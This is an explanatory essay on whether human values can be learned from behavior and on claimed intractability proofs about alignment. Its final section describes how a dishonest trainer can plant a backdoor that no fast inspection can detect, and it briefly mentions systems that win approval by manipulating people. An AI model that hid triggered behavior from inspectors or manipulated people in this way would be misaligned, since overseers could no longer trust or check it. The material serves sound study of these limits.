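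Such a shortfall doesn't establish computational hardness either. There may be too little training data, or the network may be unable to represent the preferences. More data and larger networks should help with these problems. Failed experiments can't rule out every fast algorithm, so if accuracy still stayed low, one would suspect a computational barrier only for the training method in use, as when ordinary networks fail to learn parity.

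Tests on shifted data, such as new topics or new groups of people, measure something else again. Return to the buyer for whom tea is worth between two and three times as much as coffee. If prices in that range never came up in training, a model can predict every purchase correctly at the old prices and still have to guess when tea costs 2.5 times as much as coffee. Its errors there would reflect information missing from the data, which a faster algorithm couldn't supply. (Some differences in values never show up in behavior at any price, and the next section deals with those.)

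Even on familiar data, a reward model's accuracy on pairs can overstate how well a system will choose from a larger set. Suppose half of a model's responses are good, and a system should pick a good one 95% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues' guarantee then requires batches of eight responses, which contain 28 pairs, and an error rate of at most 0.09% on those pairs. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs has about a hundred times that error rate. A system using it may still choose well, but the guarantee no longer applies.

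## Why behavior alone does not determine values

The methods in the previous section assume that people usually choose what they value most. But someone who buys cigarettes every week may enjoy smoking, or may want to quit and keep failing. The purchases look the same either way, so inferring values from them also requires knowing what kinds of mistakes the person makes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behavior alone can't determine both a person's values and their mistakes, and argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't fix the problem.

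### Every reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and gives each action in each situation a value between $-1$ and $1$. The planner $p$ turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases and mistakes.

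The observer sees neither part, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume it knows perfectly both the policy and how the world responds to each action. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ are compatible with the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. A planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$ is compatible when paired with any reward function, so the policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

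Suppose that someone can spend each evening running or watching television, and always watches television. Let $R$ be 1 for television and $-1$ for running. At least three readings fit:

- The person is rational and has reward $R$. They like television and choose it.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational and has reward $-R$. They would rather run, but always pick the worst option.
- The person has no preferences. The reward is 0 for everything, and the planner simply outputs "television".

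An assistant that accepts the first reading will turn the television on, and one that accepts the second will hide the remote. Suppose these three are the only candidate reward functions. A planner is a rule that assigns one of the two actions to each reward function, so there are $2^3 = 8$ planners and 24 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Seeing the person watch television eliminates four of the eight pairs for each reward function, so an observer who started out thinking all 24 pairs equally likely still has no reason to favor one reward function over another.

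This barrier exists because behavior contains too little information to determine values, not because the computation is hard. More evenings of data wouldn't help, because the observer already knows what the person will do on all of them. Neither a faster computer nor even a proof that P = NP would change the result.

Regret again measures how badly an assistant could go wrong. The regret $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)$ is how much less a policy $\pi$ earns on average than the best possible policy, if the true reward function is $R$.

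Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible:

$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \ge \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

This follows from comparing a reward function $R$ with its negative, $-R$. A policy $\pi$ loses under $-R$ exactly what it earns under $R$, so its regrets under the two functions add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under $R$. At least one of these regrets must therefore be at least half the gap. In the television example, the gap is 2. An assistant that always turns the television on has a regret of 2 if the person would rather run. Flipping a coin limits the regret to 1, and no strategy can guarantee less.

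This is a worst case. The assistant's expected regret is much smaller if it has good reason to think that people rarely want the opposite of what they choose, but it can't get that reason from the policy.

### Milder ambiguities

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behavior, has other, less harmful ambiguities. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how a person ranks their options. Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless if the number of steps is fixed, a condition that *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out. If the person can keep an activity going, an extra reward per step would give them a reason to prolong it.

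A similar problem arises when we don't know how noisy someone's choices are. We can add a rationality parameter $\beta$ to the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section by multiplying the difference in rewards, $r_1-r_2$, by $\beta$. Someone who chooses the first option 73% of the time then has $\beta(r_1-r_2) = 1$. The rewards might differ by 1 with $\beta = 1$, or by 2 with $\beta = 1/2$. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, an observer who assumes the wrong noise level just infers a rescaled reward. The ambiguity is this mild only because the observer assumes that $\beta$ is positive, since $\beta = -1$ also fits if the second option's reward is higher by 1.

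Other ambiguities shrink as the data become more varied. For example, a person's choices at a new price ratio can show how much more they value tea than coffee. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that if a person's environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward will carry over to new environments even if the data don't fully determine it. Unknown rationality is a worse problem because each new choice is open to the same three readings, so no range of environments is guaranteed to resolve it.

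### Why simplicity does not pick the right reading

Scientists face a version of this problem all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any dataset, and they usually prefer the simplest. The anti-rational reading certainly seems more contrived than the rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has three steps:

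1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do this is short. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few short instructions turn the policy into a compatible pair that tells us nothing about values. One such pair combines a planner that always outputs the policy with a reward of 0. Another has a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Reversing both parts of this second pair gives a third. All three are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair.
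3. Two minus signs turn any pair $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. So whichever pair is right, one with exactly the opposite values is about equally simple.

They also conjecture that the right pair is considerably more complex than the uninformative ones. It has to specify how large a person's mistakes are in every situation. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

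Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conjecture but don't prove it, and it is the weakest part of their case. The behavior is itself complex, so the right pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate it. The shortest descriptions of the uninformative pairs would then contain the right pair, making them slightly longer than its own description. The main evidence against this possibility is that nobody has found a simple procedure for computing a person's mistakes from their behavior.

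Without the conjecture, the three steps show only that the pairs are nearly tied in length. A small gap can still matter because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability. A gap of 10 bits makes the shorter pair about a thousand times as likely as the longer one. When the gap is this small, which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. The two minus signs add length in one language, but another might have a built-in instruction that makes the reversed planner shorter.

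The choice of language can matter far more than this. The complexities that two languages assign to an object differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, a language could encode the right pair as the single symbol 0, which would make it the simplest pair. The results therefore hold only for "reasonable" languages, in which the operations in the three steps add at most a small number of bits. Which languages are reasonable is an open question, but an observer couldn't design a language that favors the right pair without already knowing a good deal about it.

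Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that always outputs the policy runs about as fast as the policy itself. Some people have proposed requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three uninformative pairs above, but one could divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion by using the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

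### Supplying the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people want or how well they reason, which observation alone can't establish. One such assumption, that people are not perfectly anti-rational, rules out the second reading of the television watcher.

People clearly make such assumptions, because they often agree about one another's mistakes. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) showed that a program can reproduce some of these judgments. Participants watched a figure in a maze try to reach one of three gems. In one video, the figure used up a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and got stuck at the second. Participants recognized that the figure wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. A standard model of noisy rationality shifted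 toward the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. A model that plans only a few steps ahead made the same inference as the participants, and its judgments over all 16 videos correlated with the participants' average judgments at 0.87.

The experiment had usable data from only 18 participants, all in the United States, who knew the goal was one of three gems. Judgments about real life vary more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which American and Indian participants explained the same behavior differently, and in which people disagreed about which gamble was rational to choose. People do share some assumptions, but these may not be detailed enough to identify one reward function.

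A person's mistakes can even help an observer infer their values, if the observer knows what those mistakes are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever rewards lie near it, so the choice reveals nothing about which reward they prefer. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, and so reveals that preference.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much difference an assumption makes. They simulated agents moving around grids with good and bad squares. Some agents planned optimally, and others were shortsighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A neural network had to learn both how the agents planned and which squares they valued. They then calculated how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would earn if it used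 the values the network had inferred.

A network whose planner was first trained to imitate an optimal agent averaged 86%, compared with 3% for a network without that training. Yet the second network was better at predicting what the agents would do. On new grids, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, while the first predicted 64%. Accurate predictions of behavior therefore didn't show that a network had learned the right values. With real people, nobody has the true rewards to check against. Assuming the wrong planner doesn't make an algorithm visibly fail, either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the algorithm still infers a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own.

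An observer who assumes less about how people choose can infer less about what they value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that people learn from experience, so that their average loss from not taking the best action shrinks toward zero. An observer can then do well by always guessing that the person's latest action is the best one. But the paper proves that no observer can reliably recover the full reward function. For example, someone who settles on television may like it a little more than running or a lot more, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

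An observer who asks people about their values still has to interpret the answers, because answers are behavior too. A perfectly anti-rational person would presumably give the opposite of a true answer, so the observer has to assume that people generally mean what they say. This reasonable assumption rules out the worst interpretations, but it leaves many details open because answers depend on how the question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment in which 48% of participants selected an option when they chose directly between two, but only 12% of another group favored it when they had to state what would make the two options equally good. An observer who believes both groups needs a further assumption about which question better reflects people's values.

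*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that observers can infer some of a person's values from others they already know, so a few trusted answers about what someone values could still help a lot. For example, we know that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we've never seen them avoid one, because we know they value their health. This method needs some known values to start from, and it assumes that people reason sensibly about how to get what they want.

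In the comments on Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a reader asked whether a few obvious assumptions would be enough to infer a person's values from their behavior. For example, if someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, we can reject every reading in which they wanted to stab themselves. Armstrong agreed that such tests eliminate the uninformative pairs, but he expected many wrong reward functions that are simpler than the right one to remain. He added that nobody had spelled out the assumptions in enough detail to make the inference work. Both accepted that an observer must add some assumptions, but they disagreed about how much to add.

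Looking inside the brain might provide some of the information about values that behavior does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and believe her cards are better. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confident manner that his cards are better. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning depends on her cards in the first and on his behavior in the second. An observer could tell the two apart from her brain activity, but only after working out what that activity represents.

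### When predicting approval is enough

A system that only has to predict what people will approve of may not need to separate their values from their mistakes, because approval is itself behavior and therefore part of the policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system that imitates people doesn't need to know their true intentions, as long as the preferences it infers help it imitate them. Predicting approval is probably enough for tasks whose results people can judge well, such as writing a clear summary.

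Predicting human approval perfectly isn't enough when people approve of the wrong thing, because the predictor will reproduce their mistakes. Existing reward models show signs of this. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that the scores of ten reward models changed with the framing of a prompt in ways that resemble human biases. Reward models also pick up values from sources other than human approval. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the values reflected in their scores differed significantly depending on which language model the developers had started from.

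A system can also win approval by changing the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a manipulative advertisement that gets people to buy a product. A naive system infers from the purchases that people really like the product. To count this as manipulation, the system needs a reward function under which the purchase is a mistake, and it can't infer one from the purchases alone.

### Choices with no preference behind them

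So far, we have assumed that the person has a true reward function, even if the observer can't identify it, but for some choices there may be no such function. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better, but they weren't equally good either, because a small advantage, such as a chance to contribute slightly more to the war, wouldn't have settled the choice. Philosophers call such options incommensurable and use small improvements to test for them.

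A reward function can't represent incommensurability, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Suppose someone finds Lisbon and Barcelona incommensurable as vacation destinations but has to book a flight, and books Lisbon. A learner will record a preference for Lisbon. The same booking could come from a person who preferred Lisbon all along, or from one who had no preference at first and formed one by thinking it over. Wang argues that choice data can't distinguish these three cases.

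Better experiments can recover part of what a forced choice hides. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants may select several items from a menu. Those who select everything get a random item. The others later choose again and lose some money if they pick something outside their first selection. These rules give people a reason to report their preferences carefully, but few datasets come from experiments like this.

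A minority of philosophers deny that incommensurability exists. They hold that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal, and that hard choices are hard only because we don't know which is true. If they are right, there is still a true reward function to look for. Wang rejects this view and sketches a system that could recognize hard choices. It would contain several reward functions that weigh a person's goals slightly differently, and it would report a preference only if all of them ranked the options the same way.

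Suppose Lisbon scores 7 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 7. A reward function that puts 60% of the weight on cost ranks Lisbon higher, by 6.2 to 5.8, and one that puts 60% on architecture ranks Barcelona higher by the same margin. If a cheaper hotel raises Lisbon's cost score to 7.2, the two functions still rank the cities differently, as they should for incommensurable options. A single reward function with equal weights would score both cities 6 at first, then rank Lisbon higher after the same improvement. Wang hasn't tested whether a system with multiple reward functions is practical. Its designers would also have to decide which weights are acceptable, which is another normative assumption.

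## Proofs that learning human behavior or values is intractable

Several recent papers claim to prove that no fast method can produce an AI system that behaves like a person, or one that reliably acts on people's values. These claims are broader than the results so far. With a sound proof of this kind, there would be no need to ask which function class human values belong to. Most of the mathematics in these papers is correct, but the assumptions don't describe people.

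### The AI-by-Learning problem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that creating human-like AI through machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with human behavior. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

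In the formal version, each situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviors, and $B_s$ contains the ones that a person might show in situation $s$. The engineer has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some polynomial in $n$. The engineer is also allowed to fail on most attempts. Real developers have worse data and higher standards, so van Rooij and colleagues reason that if this problem is intractable, the real one must be too.

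Their proof starts from a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that pair an $n$-bit input $x$ with a single bit $y$, and promises that one of two things is true:

- A fast program of size at most $k$ predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly.
- No program of size at most $k$, fast or slow, is right with probability above $1/2 + 1/2^{n^{1-\gamma}}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

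The task is to say which. A 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is NP-hard, so no fast randomized algorithm can do it unless such algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as the human response to it, and set $K = k$.
2. Run the learning method on some of the examples, and test the resulting program on new ones. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
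3. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

Suppose $n = 100$, $\gamma = 1/2$ and the method beats guessing by one percentage point. In the "perfect" case its program is right 51% of the time, and in the "chance" case at most 50.1%. With 200,000 new examples, the probability of mistaking one case for the other is below one in 3,000. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable, so no such method exists.

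This argument is much like the box argument for pseudorandom functions, but the theorem doesn't rule out a fast learner whose programs are longer than $k$. In the "chance" case, a longer program might still predict $y$ well, so a learner that may write longer programs could beat guessing in both cases, and the test would no longer separate them. The box argument covers programs of any practical length, but it needs the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist.

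Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human only until someone tests it rigorously, and that its behavior will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

### Any data or human data?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, pointed out that $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behavior in the description of the problem, but becomes whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies in the proof. A method that learns well from human data could fail on those other distributions, and then the reduction wouldn't work.

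Human data are highly structured. Photographs of natural scenes have regularities at every scale, and human chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, so we can exclude many distributions before seeing any data. If the learner has to succeed on every distribution, AI-by-Learning is just the general problem of learning a function from examples, which Valiant already knew to be intractable in 1984. As Guerzhoy (2026) explains in a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the proof does establish that, under standard assumptions, a fast process can generate data that systems like today's language models can't learn, but it doesn't establish that people generate such data.

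Guerzhoy also showed that the same argument leads to a false conclusion about image classification. If we replace "human behavior" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of labeled photographs, nothing else in the proof changes. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it years ago.

One possible reply to Guerzhoy's objection is that classifying photographs is a narrow task, whereas human thought is general. Van Rooij and Guest draw this distinction in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, though they don't discuss the objection. They accept that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and deny only that the systems can do so across all domains. They restate the theorem in strong terms, saying that the sun will die out before machine learning produces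 human-level AI.

The proof does not distinguish between narrow and general tasks, although the distinction may matter in practice. In the reduction, a situation is any string of bits and there are only two possible behaviors, so the argument applies equally to both kinds of task. If narrow tasks are nevertheless learnable because their data are structured, anyone claiming that human behavior as a whole is intractable to learn must show that it lacks enough structure to be learnable too.

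Van Rooij and colleagues meant the low standard of success as a concession, but it causes another problem when $\mathcal{D}$ really is human behavior. Suppose someone says hello in 1% of situations. A program that says hello back in those situations and outputs random strings in all others beats guessing by almost one percentage point. This program meets the formal standard unless greetings become extremely rare as situations get more complex. AI-by-Learning as defined is therefore easy for actual human data, and solving it doesn't require anything close to human-like behavior, so a useful theorem would need a higher standard.

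Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case against claims that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a method that provably finds the target in a realistic time. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved inevitability. Van Rooij and colleagues' advice to test human-likeness rigorously is also sound, and neither point depends on the theorem.

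### Ciphers in human behavior

A defender could try to repair the proof by finding a pattern in human behavior that is as hard to learn as a cipher. Such patterns technically exist, because people can compute ciphers by hand.

Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. People have limited working memory, so they usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation. If the training data include those steps, learning may become much easier, as it does for a learner that sees whole chains of thought. Without them, the problem can become hard in an uninteresting way. For example, nobody can predict a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. People may also carry out only known algorithms and close variants, rather than arbitrary ones, and a learner whose training data include code for these has a much easier task.

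Behaving like a person is also different from predicting a particular person's secrets. Someone who watches a spy encrypt messages can't predict the next one either. A human-like system only needs the ability to encrypt a message when it has a key, which ordinary software already has.

The repair matters for human values only if the hard-to-learn part is something people care about. For example, their judgments of what is fair or kind would have to follow a hidden rule that a fast learner couldn't work out from their other judgments or the reasons they give. None of the theorems in this section shows that human values are like this.

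### How much communication agreement takes

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how many messages people and AI systems must exchange before they agree. The model has $N$ agents and $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ possible states, and a function $f$ gives each state a value between 0 and 1, which could represent how good the result would be.

One person, Alice, and one robot, Rob, each start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every state, and with some private information that narrows down the true state. They take turns sending messages, which can be their current estimates of $f$. When Rob hears Alice's estimate, he rules out every state in which she would have sent a different one. They agree on a task once their estimates differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

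Nayebi proved that rational agents with unlimited computing power will agree on all the tasks after at most

$$O\left(MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

messages. For one task and two agents, this is $O(D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2))$.

The first term comes from the differences between the agents' priors. Until they agree, one of them will soon receive a message that surprises it and lets it distinguish states it couldn't tell apart before. With $D$ states, this can happen only about $D$ times per agent. By then, the agents' beliefs are consistent with a single shared prior, which they can adopt. The second term covers the rest of the conversation, in which they bring their estimates within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

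Suppose thirty yes-or-no facts describe a task, so it has $2^{30}$ states, or about $10^9$. With both tolerances at 0.1, the accuracy term is $1/(0.01 \times 0.01) = 10^4$, so the state term is about 100,000 times as large. Ignoring constants, at one message per second, the state term amounts to 34 years of conversation and the accuracy term to less than three hours.

Nayebi cites a result by Scott Aaronson that two agents with a common prior need only $O(1/(\delta\varepsilon^2))$ messages, regardless of the number of states. In the example, that is about 1,000 messages, or 17 minutes. Nayebi considers a common prior too much to assume for people and AI systems, since even two people are unlikely to have one. But the bound for agents without a common prior is the same whether their priors differ slightly or completely, so it may be far too pessimistic for an AI system that has learned from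 human writing.

The 34 years is also only an upper bound, so less conversation might be enough. Nayebi also proves a lower bound by constructing tasks for which the agents must exchange $\Omega(MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits, whatever method they use. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, and for two agents, one task and tolerances of 0.1, it is only a few bits.

The number of states can matter very little, as the task in Nayebi's own proof shows. Alice and Rob each hold a private number, and $f$ is proportional to their sum. If each number has $2^{15}$ equally likely values, there are $2^{30}$ states. Yet if each agent sends the first three binary digits of their number, the two estimates of $f$ will differ by less than 0.07. Six bits are enough because the task has a simple structure and the agents share a prior.

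Communication does have to grow with the number of agents, because each one knows something that the others don't, but the lower bound's factor of $N^2$ is too large for this task. The proof adds up the bits needed by every pair of agents, even though a single message can serve many pairs. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold a number that contributes between 0 and 0.5 to $f$. Every agent can send 13 bits of its number to one coordinator, which adds them up and sends everyone a 14-bit total. All the estimates then lie within 0.05 of that total, so any two differ by at most 0.1. This takes about 27,000 bits, which is far less than one bit for each of the 499,500 pairs.

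The number of tasks $M$ is a more serious obstacle. If there are exponentially many unrelated tasks, the agents need exponentially many bits even in the best case. In Nayebi's construction, agreeing on one task gives no information about the next. But a person's values usually carry over from one task to another. Someone who wants a robot not to break the plates probably doesn't want it to break the glasses either.

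Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power and noisy messages. They can still reach agreement with high probability, but the upper bound on their time becomes exponential in the number of states, tasks and agents. Nayebi considers it more feasible to avoid a huge space of states or to use coordination methods that scale well. In the example, the space shrinks to 1,024 relevant states if only ten of the thirty facts affect what Alice wants and both agents know which ten. The bound then falls to about 11,000 messages, or three hours.

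Two agents in this framework can agree on a wrong estimate of $f$, so agreement doesn't guarantee that they have learned someone's values correctly. The framework also assumes that messages carry their intended meaning, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity between values and mistakes.

### Two claims that depend on the worst case

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model learns to give responses that a reward model scores highly. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, claim that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values accurately, remain reliable when conditions change or someone attacks it, and need only polynomial time and data. They call this a trilemma. For a global population, they say the first two goals together take on the order of $2^d$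 operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. At $d = 50$, that is about $10^{15}$ operations.

The difficulty does not come from the size of the population. Sahoo and colleagues call a system representative if it estimates how much people value its behavior, on average across the population, to within $\varepsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, a survey of about 38,000 randomly chosen people gives this average to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Comparing many possible systems adds only a term proportional to the logarithm of their number to the required sample size. The average can hide a minority who strongly object, but that is a weakness of the definition, not a computational barrier.

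The work required is exponential because the system must perform well under the worst possible disturbance, while the set of possible disturbances grows without limit. If disturbances instead arise at random, as in Sahoo and colleagues' formal definition, testing takes much less work. About 4,600 random trials without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Sahoo and colleagues themselves suggest testing around 100 realistic scenarios instead of $2^{100}$ possible contexts. This avoids the exponential work but gives up the worst-case guarantee.

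Yao (2025) goes further in *The Alignment Trap*, calling safe, highly capable AI a logical impossibility. The paper's central computational claim is that checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete. A single harmful input is enough to prove a system unsafe, but there may be no comparably short proof that a system is safe. This result assumes that a system is safe only if *no* possible input leads to a catastrophe. It also concerns the hardest systems to check, so it doesn't rule out that developers could build systems that are easy to check.

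An inspector who accepts a small error rate can test random inputs instead. Verifying an error rate below one in a billion, the level Yao considers necessary, would take about 4.6 billion tests without a failure. That number is large, but it doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the input. However, random tests are poor protection against an adversary who searches for the rare harmful input, so Yao's worst-case standard is reasonable in some settings.

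Yao's other arguments are weaker. One is that we use machine learning because we can't list all the rules for good behavior, yet teaching a rule takes examples comprehensive enough to amount to such a list. Learning theory contradicts the second claim. A parity function on 512 bits has $2^{512}$ possible inputs, but 36,000 examples are enough to learn it. Yao also argues that safe systems have measure zero, so a system chosen at random would almost never be safe. But training doesn't choose systems at random. The line $y = 2x$ has measure zero among all straight lines, and two exact points are enough to find it.

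### What a convincing proof would need

A proof that human values are intractable to learn would first have to describe the distribution of human data. It would need a class of plausible people and situations rather than a single fixed distribution, because for any fixed distribution, some program already has the right answer built in. It would then have to show that some of those people's values contain a hard problem. Vardi's hardness result for juntas shows how demanding this is, since it relies on choices among tables computed from ciphertexts, which nobody faces in everyday life. Guerzhoy adds that a mathematical reduction requires a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has supplied.

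The proof would also have to let the learner start with useful assumptions. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method is better than another on average over all possible problems, but one method can be far better on a particular kind of problem. Convolutional networks, for example, learn easily from photographs, and researchers believe this is because their design suits the structure of natural images. AI-by-Learning allows any method, but because the data can follow any distribution, no built-in assumption is reliably useful. A proof about people would have to show that learning stays hard even for a method designed around what we know about human psychology. Guerzhoy grants that we may never find the right assumptions for human-level AI, but says nobody has proved that we can't.

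### Do people show that values are learnable?

People often learn a good deal about one another's values from a few conversations, and children learn the norms of whatever culture they grow up in. They do this with limited computing power and limited data, which looks like direct evidence that learning human values is tractable.

Guerzhoy makes a related argument about language. Physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings were computationally intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here, perhaps one we can observe only because we are its result. Guerzhoy takes this as a reason not to assume P ≠ NP in such debates, but a simpler conclusion is that producing such beings isn't intractable. The argument doesn't directly answer van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't learn from a dataset of human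 behavior. They also allow for human thought to be fast, and a process that runs fast can still be hard to learn.

People's understanding of one another is more relevant evidence because it concerns learning, but people start with similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, which might work like a secret key. Two computers with the same key can predict each other's pseudorandom outputs perfectly, while no fast algorithm without the key can do better than guessing. If people understand one another partly because they share a "key" that an AI system lacks, their success would show that a fast learner exists, but not that developers can find it.

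This can't be the whole explanation, because people also learn things that their biology doesn't settle, such as what counts as rude in a country they move to as adults. Accurate reward models are better evidence about outsiders, since they predict many human preferences without having a human brain. But they start from language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which may supply much of what people get from their shared biology. That is still encouraging for developers, because they can collect human writing.

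This evidence applies only up to the accuracy that people actually achieve. Close friends still misjudge each other's wants, and observers who agree about someone's values may agree only because they share mistaken assumptions about how people reason.

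## Hidden behavior that no fast inspection can detect

Nobody has shown that human values contain a computationally hard problem, but a dishonest trainer can deliberately build one into a model to hide behavior. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some behavior hidden this way is undetectable by any fast inspection.

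The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The model is accurate when the bank tests it on applications it has held back. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants. The model's hidden response to these changes is called a backdoor, and the changed applications are its triggers.

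### The inspector's game

We can use a game to define what it means for the bank to be unable to find the backdoor. There are two training procedures, an honest one and a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. A referee flips a coin to choose a procedure, runs it, and gives the inspector the finished model without the key. The inspector then has to say which procedure produced the model. The inspector may know exactly how the dishonest procedure works, so only the key is secret.

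An inspector's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{inspector answers altered} \mid \text{altered}] - \Pr[\text{inspector answers altered} \mid \text{honest}].$$

An inspector who flags 60% of altered models and 40% of unaltered ones has an advantage of 0.2 and classifies models correctly 60% of the time. A backdoor is undetectable if every polynomial-time inspector has a negligible advantage.

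In the black-box version of the game, the inspector can only choose inputs and see the model's outputs. In the white-box version, the inspector also sees the architecture and every weight. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because an inspector who has the weights can also run the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version, where the inspector sees only averages such as the error rate, as in the bank's accuracy test.

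An undetectable backdoor can't make the model noticeably less accurate, because measuring accuracy is a fast inspection. For the same reason, triggers must be extremely rare among ordinary inputs. The game is about inspecting the model as a whole. The next section considers whether a detector could recognize a trigger when one arrives.

### What a working detector would make possible

Suppose an engineer has built a fast detector that wins the white-box game 60% of the time. Now take a problem that researchers believe is hard, such as deciding whether some numbers are pure noise or contain a secret pattern. In the 2022 white-box proofs, honest training starts from noise, dishonest training starts from patterned numbers, and the two procedures are otherwise identical. The engineer could therefore attack the hard problem as follows:

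1. Take the numbers of unknown origin and run the rest of the training procedure on them. This produces an honest model if the numbers are noise and an altered model if they contain the pattern.
2. Give the model to the detector.
3. Answer "noise" if the detector's verdict is "honest", and "pattern" if it is "altered".

This gives the right answer 60% of the time and takes only as long as one training run and one inspection. If no fast algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing on the hard problem, the detector can't exist. Like the box argument for pseudorandom functions, the proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it also covers interpretability tools and AI inspectors that nobody has built yet.

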